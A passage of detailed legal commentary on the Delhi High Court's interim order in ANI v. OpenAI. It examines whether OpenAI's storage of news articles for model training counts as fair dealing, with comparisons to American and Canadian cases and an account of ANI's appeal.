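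This second ground depends on facts that could change at trial. ANI's stories also appear on its subscribers' websites, and Justice Bansal recorded at paragraph 16 that developers usually take web text from large collections such as Common Crawl. Some of ANI's articles could have reached OpenAI from a subscriber's paid pages or from a site that had no right to publish them, and paragraph 200 would not cover those copies.

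Justice Bansal cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American case about an AI developer's collection of books, to explain the difference between lawful and unlawful sources. He summarised it at paragraph 199 as holding that scanning lawfully acquired books was fair use, but obtaining copies from "shadow libraries" (websites that offer pirated books) was not.

The publishers and the music industry cited *Bartz* against OpenAI, arguing that a developer cannot defend its training if the first copy was unauthorised. The think tank IGAP replied that Anthropic had used the pirated books to build a permanent, general-purpose library, whereas OpenAI uses its data only for training. Justice Bansal instead distinguished *Bartz* by the source of the copies (paragraph 199). IGAP's distinction might protect a developer that downloaded pirated books, trained on them and kept no library, but Justice Bansal's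 would not.

The judge's main holding is in tension with *Bartz*, which he cited. If the Act sets no condition about the source of text, then whether a developer buys a book or downloads it from a shadow library should not matter under the purpose test, but it mattered a great deal in *Bartz*. Commentators disagree about the result. SpicyIP concludes that lawful access is not a prerequisite, while Intepat writes that the court did not decide whether the defence covers pirated, paywalled or access-controlled sources.

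The wording of paragraph 201 supports SpicyIP's reading, since it limits the condition to computer programmes and makes no exception for pirated text. But no pirated text was before the court, so a later judge could treat that paragraph as broader than the case required. Intepat's reading is safer for a developer to follow. A judge could also accept paragraph 201 in full and still hold that using pirated copies is unfair, although none of Justice Bansal's three fairness questions concerns where the copies came from.

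### Would a lawful-access condition hollow out the exception?

SpicyIP welcomes the holding, arguing that a lawful-access condition would make people buy a copy or pay for digital access before they could rely on fair dealing. In its view, the cost would defeat the purpose of the exception, especially in education, where many useful works are behind paywalls. This overstates the problem a little, because the researcher at paragraph 197 has lawful access through a public library and pays nothing. Fair dealing also concerns what people may do with a work, and does not oblige anyone to supply it for free.

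In *DPIIT Working Report*, a SpicyIP post from before the judgment, Byadwal (2026) describes a critic who downloads a book from a shadow library and then reviews it. If *Bartz* applied in India, the critic could not claim fair dealing, however fair the review. He calls this reasoning a "poisonous use" theory, after the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence.

His example shows how far ANI's reading would extend. The Explanation applies to all three purposes in the clause, so a condition on stored works would also bind critics and reporters. A journalist who saved a leaked memo to report on it would be storing a copy that the owner never authorised, so ANI's reading might also restrict reporting by news agencies, including ANI.

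Byadwal also argues that a person may bypass a paywall for fair dealing. He relies on Section 65A, which Parliament added in 2012. It imposes up to two years in prison and a fine on anyone who circumvents a technological protection "with the intention of infringing" copyright. Its second subsection exempts acts done for a purpose that the Act does not expressly prohibit. He adds that after Yahoo India complained that the section would interfere with fair use, a parliamentary committee endorsed the approach and mentioned the public interest in "facilitating access to work by the public".

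This is a reasonable reading of Section 65A, since a person whose copying is fair dealing does not intend to infringe. But Byadwal concedes that someone could treat the bypassing itself as evidence of intent to infringe, and that the exemption may not cover commercial AI developers. A developer that satisfies Section 52 could also still be liable under the Information Technology Act, 2000 for how it got past the paywall. Section 43 of that Act penalises unauthorised access and downloading, and the IT ministry told Parliament in February 2025 that the Act regulates the scraping of public data for AI training, according to Mondaq.

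Government policy may move the other way. Byadwal quotes a DPIIT working paper that proposes lawful access as a "prerequisite" for training. Under its licensing plan, developers would have to pay to get past paywalls. He objects that the paper treats this condition as already the norm, and that the condition would apply only to future training. Indian start-ups would then have to pay for access, while OpenAI would keep the benefit of what it had already collected.

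### Free to read, but free to copy?

ANI told the court that public availability gives OpenAI no right to copy its work (CMS, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*). Chaitanya Kumar Verma makes the same objection in Bar and Bench, accusing the court of confusing "accessibility with authorisation". He writes that a publisher who puts an article online invites people to read it but does not license them to reproduce it. The owner's right does not depend on having put up a technical barrier.

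His view of the law is right, and most of the order is consistent with it. Justice Bansal held that storing an article reproduces it, whether or not the article is free to read. If free availability had amounted to a licence, he would not have needed Section 52. He considered the free website only when he asked whether OpenAI's copies came from an improper source.

One sentence in paragraph 200 is open to the criticism. In it, Justice Bansal inferred from the articles' free availability that OpenAI had not obtained "an infringing copy". Free availability shows that the copy on ANI's website was lawful, but whether OpenAI's own copy infringes depends on the whole fair-dealing analysis, including the fairness test, which he had not yet reached.

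### Crawler blocking and the opt-out charge

Verma also claims that the court shifted the onus onto ANI by saying that ANI should have blocked OpenAI's crawler. In his view, this imports a European rule under which creators must opt out of copying, whereas Indian law requires a company to ask first.

The remarks he has in mind are at paragraphs 262 and 263, after the fair-dealing analysis ends at paragraph 256. They concern the balance of convenience, one of the requirements for an injunction. Justice Bansal noted that ANI had not blocked crawlers from its own website. He said its subscribers could also block them from theirs, and had perhaps chosen not to for commercial reasons, though he was guessing about the reasons. ANI does not control its subscribers' sites, but it could ask them in its contracts to block crawlers.

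ANI's failure to block crawlers therefore helped OpenAI resist an interim injunction, but it did not make the storage count as fair dealing. A publisher that never blocks crawlers keeps its copyright and can still sue for damages. It may find an interim injunction harder to get, though ANI's offer of a licence also counted heavily against its request for one.

Parliament wrote a limited opt-out into the Act in 2012, so Verma is not quite right that the opt-out is unknown in India. Clause (c) protects storage for electronic links only where the owner has not "expressly prohibited" the links. Clause (a) has no similar words, which suggests, under the court's method of comparing clauses, that an owner cannot opt out of fair dealing.

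That leaves publishers worse off than an opt-out rule would. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has a general exception for text and data mining, but owners can exclude their works from it by expressly reserving their rights. Justice Bansal gave Indian publishers no equivalent right. They can try to block crawlers by technical means, but he did not hold that a developer who ignores a block loses the protection of Section 52(1)(a).

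## Was OpenAI's use of the articles fair?

A use for a listed purpose still infringes copyright if it is unfair, and the Act does not define fairness. The Delhi High Court surveyed seven Indian decisions in paragraphs 220 to 234 and found no test that courts apply consistently. Justice Bansal therefore wrote a three-question test for this case and answered all three questions in OpenAI's favour.

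### The tests in earlier cases

In *Narendera*, the guide-book case, Justice Bhat drew on the four American fair-use factors and gave most weight to whether a use is "transformative", meaning different enough in purpose that it does not merely replace the original. On appeal, in *Bhandari*, the Division Bench applied much the same test but used the term "derivative work". A guide would pass if it took students through a textbook's problems step by step, but not if it mostly repeated the textbook.

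Other judges considered different factors. In *Blackwood*, the Madras High Court considered how much the defendant had copied and how important the copied material was. In *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News* (2008), a Delhi dispute over cricket footage on news channels, the court took three factors from English law: whether the dealing competes commercially with the owner, whether the work is already public, and the amount and importance of what the defendant took. In *Chintamani Rao*, the judge asked whether the copying was proportionate and whether the defendant had added any intellectual effort.

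Ramanujan objected that *Narendera* and *Bhandari* had applied the transformative test to reviews and teaching, not to private use. He preferred to ask, as in *Blackwood*, how much the defendant copied and whether it meant to compete. Justice Bansal saw no reason not to apply the principles in *Bhandari* to private use as well (paragraph 227). That is reasonable, since the words "fair dealing" govern all three purposes in the clause. But in the guide-book cases the judges could compare a new book with the old one. A stored training copy is not a new work, so Justice Bansal compared ANI's articles with ChatGPT instead, and much of his fairness analysis is about the product.

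### Three questions and a treaty

At paragraph 236, he set out the questions:

1. Is OpenAI's use of ANI's articles limited to training the models behind ChatGPT?
2. Would the use result in economic competition and prejudice ANI's legitimate interests, causing actual or potential damage?
3. Do the functions that OpenAI performs through ChatGPT serve the overall public interest?

He tied these questions to "the facts and circumstances of the case", so a later judge could choose others.

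Justice Bansal also described these questions as broadly in line with Article 9 of the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright. Article 9(2) lets countries permit copying "in certain special cases" if it does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The question about harm echoes this wording, but the question about public interest departs from it, because copying that conflicts with normal exploitation fails under Article 9(2) however useful it is. The word "unreasonably" leaves some room to weigh benefits, but only for copying that does not conflict with normal exploitation. Justice Bansal also did not ask whether training on much of the public web is a "special case".

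To connect the treaty with Indian law, he cited a 1983 statement by Parliament that the Copyright Act conforms to the Berne Convention. That statement refers to the treaty's 1948 text, which doesn't contain Article 9(2) because the article was added in 1967. The error has little practical effect, because India must now comply with the later text under the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement.

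### Did OpenAI use the articles only for training?

Justice Bansal found that OpenAI's use of the articles was fair (paragraphs 241 to 243). ANI had not shown that the models memorise its articles or repeat them to the public. Two documents filed by OpenAI described models that use training material to generate new responses. No one had shown the court an instance of OpenAI using ANI's articles for anything other than training.

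This last point is too broad. Justice Bansal himself found that ChatGPT answers questions about the news by fetching current web pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and that it summarises ANI's articles in this way. His conclusion holds if it covers only the copies that OpenAI stored for training. A developer that also used its stored collection to answer users' questions would have trouble satisfying this part of the test.

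For most developers, considering purpose again under the fairness test adds little. Justice Bansal had already relied on OpenAI's training-only purpose when he found that its use was private. A company that passes the purpose test on that basis will almost always pass this part of the fairness test too, so the result depends mainly on harm.

### Does ChatGPT compete with ANI?

Justice Bansal concluded at paragraph 246 that ANI and OpenAI use the articles for fundamentally different purposes and that ChatGPT's responses are not substitutes for ANI's articles. ANI earns money from subscribers and advertising. People use ChatGPT to write, translate, study and create images, among other things. When they ask about the news, it gives summaries or snippets with a reference to the source. Justice Bansal compared this to an AI-enabled search engine.

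This argument is convincing for ANI's subscribers. A newspaper that needs a story it is licensed to print tonight will not cancel ANI's feed because a chatbot can summarise the news. The argument is less convincing for visitors to ANI's website, because someone who wants to know who won an election may read ChatGPT's summary and not click on the link. ChatGPT's other functions do not prevent it from competing with the website, just as a supermarket competes with a bakery even though it sells much more than bread.

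ANI argued that ChatGPT's quotes and summaries divert its readers and reduce its advertising revenue. It also said that OpenAI's conduct limits ANI's chances of using AI to sell summaries. But it made these arguments on the balance of convenience, and the judge found that the record contained only "bare averments" that ANI had lost market share or subscription revenue (paragraph 250).

OpenAI could also argue that training is not responsible for any visitors ANI loses. ChatGPT can retrieve and summarise an ANI article even if no model has ever trained on one, so the loss would fall under the output claim. This is a strong point, but Justice Bansal relied on ChatGPT's news answers to find that training does not harm ANI. Any harm those answers cause should therefore also count when assessing training.

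He concluded at paragraph 251 that OpenAI's use would not cause "actual or potential damage". The lack of evidence supports the finding on actual damage, but it is weaker support for the finding on potential damage, because readers may change their habits slowly and subscribers may be tied to contracts with years to run.

### Does ChatGPT serve the public interest?

Justice Bansal listed ChatGPT's benefits at paragraphs 252 and 253, including access to information, education, scientific research, translation and tools for people with disabilities. Few people would deny these benefits, but it is harder to say how much of them comes from copying ANI's articles. OpenAI's own counsel had called those articles a minuscule part of the training data, so ChatGPT would presumably be almost as useful without them.

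OpenAI could answer that every publisher can make the same argument, and that a model trained on no news would be noticeably worse. The fairer comparison is therefore between training on news and not training on it. But then the harm to news publishers in general should also count, as should the public's interest in having someone pay for reporting. Justice Bansal acknowledged that owners' rights "remain important" but did not discuss that public interest.

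SpicyIP points out that much of the public benefit depends on ChatGPT having a free version. It asks whether the law should require developers to keep a version free or to release their models' parameters so that others can build on them. Justice Bansal imposed no such condition. If OpenAI started charging every user, the public-interest argument would be weaker, but it is not clear that OpenAI would lose the benefit of his finding.

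Because all three answers favoured OpenAI, he did not have to say what happens when they conflict. The case would be much harder if a very useful model caused a news agency to lose half its subscribers, and the test does not settle whether usefulness could outweigh that loss.

### The same facts under four tests

Suppose a company copies whole articles from a free news site and trains a commercial chatbot on them. It never shows the copies to anyone and pays no licence fee, and the news agency has no proof of lost sales. The table shows how a court would probably assess these facts under Justice Bansal's test, the three considerations in *ESPN*, the six factors in the Canadian law library case, *CCH*, and the four American factors.

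| Consideration | Justice Bansal's test | *ESPN* | *CCH* | American fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | favours the company if limited to training | not listed | favours the company if training is research; profit may count against it | favours the company if transformative; profit counts against it |
| What happens to the copies | favours the company, as part of "limited to training" | not listed | favours the company, which distributes nothing | considered with purpose |
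| Amount copied | **not listed** | against the company | against the company, unless the purpose requires whole articles | against the company, unless the purpose requires whole articles |
| Alternatives to copying | not listed | not listed | disputed | may matter to purpose and amount |
| Nature of the work | not listed | favours the company, because the articles are public | roughly neutral | favours the company, because the articles are public and factual |
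| Effect on the market | favours the company | favours the company if the two do not compete | favours the company | favours the company, but judges disagree about lost licence fees |
| Public benefit | favours the company | not listed | not a separate factor | not a separate factor |

The company could win under all four tests. Justice Bansal's is the only one under which it has nothing to explain.

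### Whole articles

Justice Bansal's own list of factors leaves out the amount copied, and he did not explain why. This is the most surprising omission, because the amount copied appears in several of the decisions he surveyed and counsel had argued about it. The Indian Music Industry said that wholesale reproduction of entire works could not be fair dealing, and Ramanujan wanted the court to consider how substantial the copying was.

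The think tank IGAP, which supported OpenAI, argued that the purpose determines how much a person may copy, and pointed out that the court in *Rameshwari* had allowed whole articles in students' course packs. In *Narendera*, Justice Bhat had written that if a work is transformative, "it might not matter that the copying is whole or substantial". Under *CCH*, copying a whole work can also be fair dealing in Canada, according to ABlawg. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case about training Meta's language models on books, the judge found it "reasonably necessary" to copy entire works because models perform better when they train on complete texts, according to Mondaq's *Two Federal Judges Rule In Separate Cases*.

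This is a good reply because a model can hardly learn how a news report moves from its opening to its background if it sees only the first two sentences. Considering the amount used might therefore have led to the same result.

But a court that considers the amount copied also has to ask whether the developer needed these works at all. OpenAI's promise to leave ANI's site out of future training suggests that it could manage without ANI's articles. OpenAI could repeat its answer that no single publisher is essential but news as a whole is. Under Justice Bansal's test, OpenAI never has to give that answer, and the court asks the same three questions whether a developer copies a single article or an agency's entire archive.

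### American cases in an Indian test

In its appeal, ANI argues that Indian law provides for "fair dealing" and not the broader "fair use", as Mishra reported. In Bar and Bench, Chaitanya Kumar Verma accuses the court of quietly importing the American doctrine after conceding that it has no persuasive value in India. The passage Verma treats as a concession is paragraph 229, where Justice Bansal recorded the Division Bench's holding in *Rameshwari* on American decisions that apply the four factors. At paragraphs 247 to 249, he quoted or relied on three such decisions to support his finding on harm: *Bartz v. Anthropic*, *Kadrey* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which Google had scanned whole books to make them searchable.

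Geist stresses that the judge declined to adopt the American fair use test, while SpicyIP says the judge combined that test's first and fourth factors, purpose and market effect, with public interest. SpicyIP's description is closer to what the judge did, since the phrase "purpose and character of use" in paragraph 246 of the judgment comes almost word for word from the American statute.

Verma's charge is still overstated, because OpenAI first had to show that its training fell within the purposes listed in Indian law. Transformative use had also entered Delhi case law years earlier, through *Narendera* and *Bhandari*. *Bhandari*, like *Rameshwari*, is a Division Bench decision, and it drew on American judgments, so Justice Bansal had authority of equal rank to set against *Rameshwari*. His reasoning would have been stronger if he had said so. Instead, he relied on a broad consensus among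 counsel that the American test does not apply, although OpenAI had cited four Indian judgments that it said had adapted the test.

The more serious problem is that he borrowed selectively from the American test. Under that test, courts also consider how much the defendant took, and American judges disagree about which kinds of market harm count. An Indian court may leave out parts of a foreign test, but it should then be careful about relying on the results.

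### What *Bartz* and *Kadrey* decided

Two judges of the same California court decided these cases two days apart, in June 2025. Both thought training a language model on books was highly transformative, but they disagreed about the harm it might cause.

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. The authors had argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup was willing to assume that it would, but he compared their complaint to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and said that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

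In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria took the same concern, which he called market dilution, much more seriously. A model may flood the market with new works that compete with the originals and reduce their sales, even if it doesn't reproduce a sentence from any of them. He considered market effect the most important factor and called Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued it offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Judge Chhabria limited the ruling to those authors and wrote that such copying will often be illegal, so companies will generally need to pay.

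Justice Bansal quoted the passage about schoolchildren at paragraph 247. In the next paragraph he said *Kadrey* made "similar observations" and quoted only its discussion of transformative purpose. He did not mention dilution in his fairness analysis, even though the Digital News Publishers Association had cited *Kadrey* on the effect of training on the market for news.

Dilution may threaten a news agency less than a novelist, because a chatbot cannot report an event that no journalist has covered. But it can produce any number of cheap rewrites of published reports. Justice Bansal's question about "potential damage" is broad enough to include harm from these rewrites, but ANI would need evidence of it.

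### The American position since the order

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for US$1.5 billion over the pirated books, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, The Rio Times reports. Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million copies from two pirate libraries, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed Judge Alsup's ruling on training.

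The first US federal appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, two months after the Delhi order, and the developer lost. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. ROSS trained it on memoranda based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters had declined to license Westlaw's content to ROSS, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the use was "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw.

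The court also found that ROSS had taken more than it needed. ROSS could have used the judicial opinions, which were free to copy, but chose the headnotes because that was easier (National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*).

That reasoning only partly helps ANI. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, whereas Justice Bansal found that ChatGPT does not replace ANI. ROSS's tool returned existing passages from judgments and could not write new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains that the Third Circuit distinguished the tool from generative models for that reason and left open whether training those models is fair use.

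A more comparable case is pending in New York, where news publishers are among those suing OpenAI. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to rule that training on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times had found no decision by 5 November.

### Is an unpaid licence fee a form of harm?

Verma's strongest criticism of the fairness finding is that OpenAI pays other news publishers millions of dollars for the right to train on their work. If people buy and sell such licences, he argues, taking the work for free is "the exact definition of financial harm". ANI had told the court about these deals as part of its case on the balance of convenience, but Justice Bansal did not mention them when he considered harm to ANI.

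Both California judges rejected this kind of argument, and Judge Chhabria did so because it is circular. A publisher loses a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, and a developer whose use is fair does not need one, so the lost fee cannot show that the use was unfair. The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned similarly in *CCH*, holding that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness because owners could otherwise extend their monopoly by offering licences. Justice Bansal relied on *CCH* for other points and could have cited it here.

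The Third Circuit took the opposite view in the ROSS case, counting harm to a potential market for headnotes as training data even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed them to anyone for that purpose. It relied partly on evidence that the company was training its own AI search products on them. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that the judges did not address circularity, but had already found the use barely transformative. The firm suggests that licensing evidence may matter only after a court has reached that conclusion.

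On that view, Verma's argument would fail in Delhi unless ANI could also overturn the finding that OpenAI's purpose is fundamentally different. The wording of the Delhi test helps him more, because "potential damage" to "legitimate commercial interests" could easily cover a market for training licences. Berne's reference to "normal exploitation" could also cover it, if selling such licences becomes normal for news agencies. The circularity objection would remain, but an Indian court would have to address it.

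LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* reports that the court found ANI unable to show a real licensing market for its content, but Justice Bansal made no such finding when he considered fairness or interim relief. He found no proof of lost market share, and later wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from multiple sources (paragraph 268). That remark is open to LiveLaw's wider criticism that courts are treating the difficulty of licensing on this scale as a reason to excuse the copying, when it could be a reason to build a collective licensing system.

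Justice Bansal relied on ANI's 7.5 million dollar offer to OpenAI only when he considered interim relief (paragraph 265), not as evidence that the copying was fair or harmless. The offer therefore played a smaller part than Verma suggests when he says that the court "weaponised" it. The figure would also be a poor measure of what training on ANI's text is worth, because it was an asking price and covered all of ANI's digital video, images and photographs as well as its news content. Baker Botts expects similar disputes in America over whether a bundled deal reflects a price for training at all.

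### Who had to prove harm?

In *CCH*, the Canadian judges put the burden of proving fairness on the defendant, and the Third Circuit likewise left it on ROSS. Justice Bansal did not say who bears that burden in India, but he relied on what ANI had failed to show on two of his three questions.

The stage of the case partly explains this, since ANI had to show a prima facie case. But once the judge had held that the storage infringes unless Section 52 covers it, OpenAI needed the exception, and it would be natural to expect OpenAI to show that its dealing was fair. The judge's description of Section 52 as a source of users' rights does not change this, because the Canadian judges used the same language and still expected the defendant to prove fairness.

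It may be better to ask which side has the evidence about lost revenue. ANI knows how many subscribers and visitors it has lost, and OpenAI does not. In *CCH*, the Supreme Court of Canada likewise held the lack of evidence against the publishers, because the law library had to prove fairness but could not see their sales figures. That supports Justice Bansal's approach to lost revenue, although the Canadian case had gone to trial and ANI's has not.

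The same reasoning works against Justice Bansal on whether OpenAI used the articles only for training. OpenAI knows what it does with its stored data, but ANI cannot find out until the parties exchange evidence, so ANI's failure to point to another use means little. He did have OpenAI's two documents, but no witness had yet answered questions about them.

The order "raises bar for publisher copyright claims", according to the headline of exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026). That is true for publishers seeking an injunction before trial, who will need figures on lost readers or revenue when they apply. It is less clear that publishers will have to disprove fairness at trial. If OpenAI has to prove fairness there, and neither side can show how training affects the market for news, OpenAI could lose because of the same lack of evidence that helped it in July.

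## Has "private use" become a safe harbour for commercial training?

Chaitanya Kumar Verma argued in Bar and Bench in August 2026 that Parliament drafted Section 52(1)(a) to protect individual readers and researchers, but that it now works as a "general corporate exemption with no limit on commerciality, provenance, or quantum". On his reading, a company may copy for profit, from any source and in any amount. His headline asks whether "private use" has become a safe harbour, a rule that shields a class of conduct from liability when stated conditions are met. Bhalla and Singhal, two practising lawyers, view the order more favourably in a separate article for the same site. They still expect much the same commercial effect, because publishers will find it considerably harder to make AI companies take licences for training.

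The Act already has something close to a safe harbour in clause (c), which covers temporary storage for providing electronic links. If the owner complains in writing, whoever is responsible for the storage must stop facilitating access for 21 days, and may resume if they receive no court order in that time. A company can know these steps in advance and follow them. Justice Bansal's reasoning gives AI developers less certainty. He chose his three fairness questions for the facts of this case, and at paragraph 235 he called fair dealing "a question of fact, degree and the overall impression carried by the Court".

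### The limits Verma says are missing

Verma is right that a profit motive does not disqualify a company from the exception, but a company can still lose because of how it makes its money. It fails the purpose test if it supplies the works themselves to customers, as the streaming service Wynk did, and it may fail the fairness test if its product competes with the copyright owner's. Most companies that train chatbots do neither, so these limits will affect few of them.

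On provenance, the order is less settled than Verma suggests, because no pirated text was before the court.

Verma's complaint about quantum is the hardest to answer, because none of the three fairness questions concerns how much a developer copies. Only the word "degree" in paragraph 235 leaves room to consider the amount, and a later judge could cite that paragraph to do so without disagreeing with Justice Bansal.

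The exemption is also less general than Verma's phrase implies. Clause (a) covers any work "not being a computer programme", so a company that trains a coding model on other people's software cannot use this defence, however private its storage. The exclusion also affects the many chatbots that write code. At paragraph 252, the Delhi High Court counted help with software development among ChatGPT's public benefits, but clause (a), which protects OpenAI's storage of news articles, does not cover stored programmes from which a model might learn to code.

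Justice Bansal's conclusion also mentions only "acts of storage" (paragraph 256). Turning a work into tokens and vectors is probably a "dealing" with it too, but he made no finding about those later stages.

### The conditions that remain

A developer who wants to rely on the order would have to match the facts on which OpenAI succeeded:

1. it keeps the copied works in a closed space, without access for the public (paragraph 211);
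2. it uses them only for training (paragraph 243);
3. the owner has not shown that the use harms its market (paragraphs 250 and 251);
4. the resulting product benefits the public (paragraphs 252 to 254).

The developer controls the first two, but the other two depend on events after the copying and can change. A model may take no readers from a newspaper in its first year and many in its third. Justice Bansal did not say when a court should measure harm, so a developer storing an article cannot know whether the storage will still count as fair when someone sues.

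OpenAI may be keeping some of the copies for a reason other than training, which complicates the training-only condition. Amit Sibal, for OpenAI, told the court that American law obliges the company to preserve its training data, and that ANI's request for deletion would conflict with that duty. A court is unlikely to find it unfair to keep files that the law requires a company to keep, but the judge did not mention Sibal's argument when he found that OpenAI stored the articles only for training.

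### Four other developers

The table applies the four conditions to developers whose circumstances differ from OpenAI's. It assumes each developer keeps its copies on its own closed servers unless otherwise stated.

| Developer | Closed storage | Training only | No proven harm | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up that trains on free blogs | yes | yes | probably | uncertain |
| A developer that trains on pirated books | yes | yes | doubtful | probably |
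| A company that publishes its training set | no | no | doubtful | probably |
| A music model that competes with the songs it learned from | yes | yes | doubtful | uncertain |

The start-up has the best chance of succeeding. Bloggers who write for free have no lost sales to prove, and those who rely on advertising income would need figures showing that they had lost readers because of the model. The start-up's weak point is public benefit. Justice Bansal considered a product with millions of Indian users, many of whom do not pay. A small company selling a tool that writes property listings can show much less benefit, especially before launch, when it has no users.

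It could rely on paragraph 253, where he treated progress in AI research as a benefit of training in its own right. If that is enough, almost every developer will satisfy the fourth condition. Otherwise, the test favours OpenAI over the small Indian developers whose growth he wanted to protect.

The developer with pirated books might pass the purpose test, but Justice Bansal's question about harm could then supply the limit on provenance that Verma finds missing. ANI's articles were free to read on its website, so OpenAI did not avoid a purchase by copying them there, whereas a developer that downloads a novel from a pirate library avoids buying a copy that was on sale. The publisher can point to that lost sale without proving a market for training licences. The loss may be only the price of one copy, which a court could consider too small to make the dealing unfair, but it would add up across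 millions of titles.

A company that publishes its training set, even as tokens, probably could not rely on private use, because its storage is no longer closed. Section 14 also reserves publication to the copyright owner as a separate act. A company that trained on private copies and released them a year later might still defend the original storage, but it would need another defence for the release. Publishing a list of web addresses would be safer, because the list contains none of the works.

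Other developers could download the published set, keep it on closed servers and claim the exception for their own copies. If a court accepted that claim, the company that had opened its data to inspection would be liable, but developers using the same data in secret would not. Justice Bansal did not consider this situation, but it follows from treating secrecy as the sign of private use without setting any condition on where the copied material came from.

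The music model raises the hardest question. The clause has covered sound recordings since 2012, so a company could argue that its training on songs is private research. But if advertisers who used to pay for songs as background music generate it with the model instead, the model's output has the same use as the songs. The company then cannot argue, as OpenAI successfully did, that its product does something fundamentally different.

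Justice Bansal's reasoning supports both sides on whether competition from a model's new works can make training unfair. His second fairness question weighs "economic competition" against the developer. If an Indian court followed it, record companies could win without showing that any generated song resembled one of theirs. But he also quoted with approval the schoolchildren passage from *Bartz*, which treats such competition as no concern of copyright. Under that reasoning, record companies could lose even if they proved that their customers had switched to generated songs. Justice Bansal did not have to choose between the two approaches because he had found that ChatGPT and ANI do not compete.

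### What is a provisional finding worth?

Justice Bansal found "no factual foundation in the plaint" for the training claim (paragraph 202) and reached fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works. The admission established copying, but not how many articles OpenAI stored, how long it kept them, which models it trained on them or who could open the files. Whether the storage was closed and the works were used only for training depends on such facts, and the judge had mainly OpenAI's own account of them.

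The judge's readings of the statute depend much less on the evidence than his finding that OpenAI treated ANI fairly. Another court could adopt his view that a company can make private use of a work, or that a commercial purpose is no bar, without any evidence about OpenAI's servers. The fairness finding is much harder to apply to other cases because it relies on what ANI failed to prove.

Verma says the court could have reached "the exact same temporary decision" without deciding so much. He is right, since either the missing factual foundation or the balance of convenience would have been enough to refuse the injunction. In the judge's defence, counsel and the court's experts had argued fair dealing at length, and if he had relied only on the dates of ANI's articles, ANI could have returned with an older article. But he could have left fair dealing for a trial with witnesses.

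Justice Bansal's findings formally bind no other court. According to the headnote of the Supreme Court of India's *State Of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka D.U. Karmachari Sanstha* (2009), prima facie findings in a non-final interim order are "only tentative and have no value as precedents". Another judge of the Delhi High Court may therefore disagree with him, and so may the judge who eventually tries ANI's suit.

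Courts sometimes rely on interim copyright rulings. Justice Bansal took his liberal reading of Section 52 partly from *Narendera*, an interim decision that a Division Bench had upheld. He distinguished *Jiwan* and the Wynk case on their facts, although he could have pointed out that both were provisional. Verma warns that interim copyright rulings tend to "transform into settled law", and the order he criticises supports his claim.

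SpicyIP welcomes the order and makes a similar prediction. It notes that interim orders in Indian intellectual-property cases often have influence "far beyond their formal precedential value". Bhalla and Singhal expect other courts and litigants to use the three fairness questions, which they describe as the first structured test of fair dealing for language models in India. They also stress that the precise limits of fair dealing are still to be decided at trial.

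That trial may be a long way off, or may never happen. A decision on interim relief generally stands until trial unless an appeal court changes it, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. Most Indian cases reach some form of resolution after the interim injunction stage, according to Asia IP's *The grant of interim injunctions in lawsuits*, but this is probably an impression from practice, since a patent lawyer quoted in the article says that Indian courts publish no statistics. If ANI and OpenAI settled, Justice Bansal's provisional reasoning could remain the fullest Indian ruling on AI training for years.

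A developer would still take a risk by relying on the order. If a court later holds that commercial training is not fair dealing, the copies the developer made in the meantime will have infringed from the start, and the owners can claim damages for them. The order makes an injunction before trial less likely but does not protect the developer from that claim.

### ANI's appeal

*ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief* (Jha) reported on 7 September 2026 that ANI had appealed to a Division Bench. The bench did not assemble for the first hearing, according to Hindustan Times' *ANI moves Delhi high court division bench in OpenAI case*. On 15 September, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora issued notice, calling on OpenAI to respond, and listed the appeal for 5 December.

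ANI also wanted immediate protection. Mint's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI’s reply on ANI plea to stop ChatGPT* reported that, according to ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, OpenAI had volunteered not to take content from ANI's website from 11 September 2024 until the July order. OpenAI's counsel had earlier dated its block to October 2024. Kumar asked the judges to continue the arrangement, but they declined to make any order "without hearing the other side", according to Hindustan Times. Their refusal is weak evidence about the merits, because OpenAI had not yet replied.

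*Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the fullest account of ANI's grounds. In the main one, ANI challenges the safe harbour by arguing that Justice Bansal stretched a closed list of purposes to cover large-scale commercial exploitation.

ANI also challenges the finding that an injunction would damage AI development and the public. It says this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of ANI's share of the training data as "minuscule". The argument is persuasive for future training because, on ANI's account, OpenAI had left ANI's website alone for almost two years while ChatGPT kept running. It is less persuasive for articles that OpenAI has already used, because removing their influence from a finished model is much harder than leaving a website out of the next one. The Broadband India Forum had also warned the court of cascading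 effects, with developers having to take licences from each news agency, newspaper and magazine. ANI could win this point and still lose on fair dealing.

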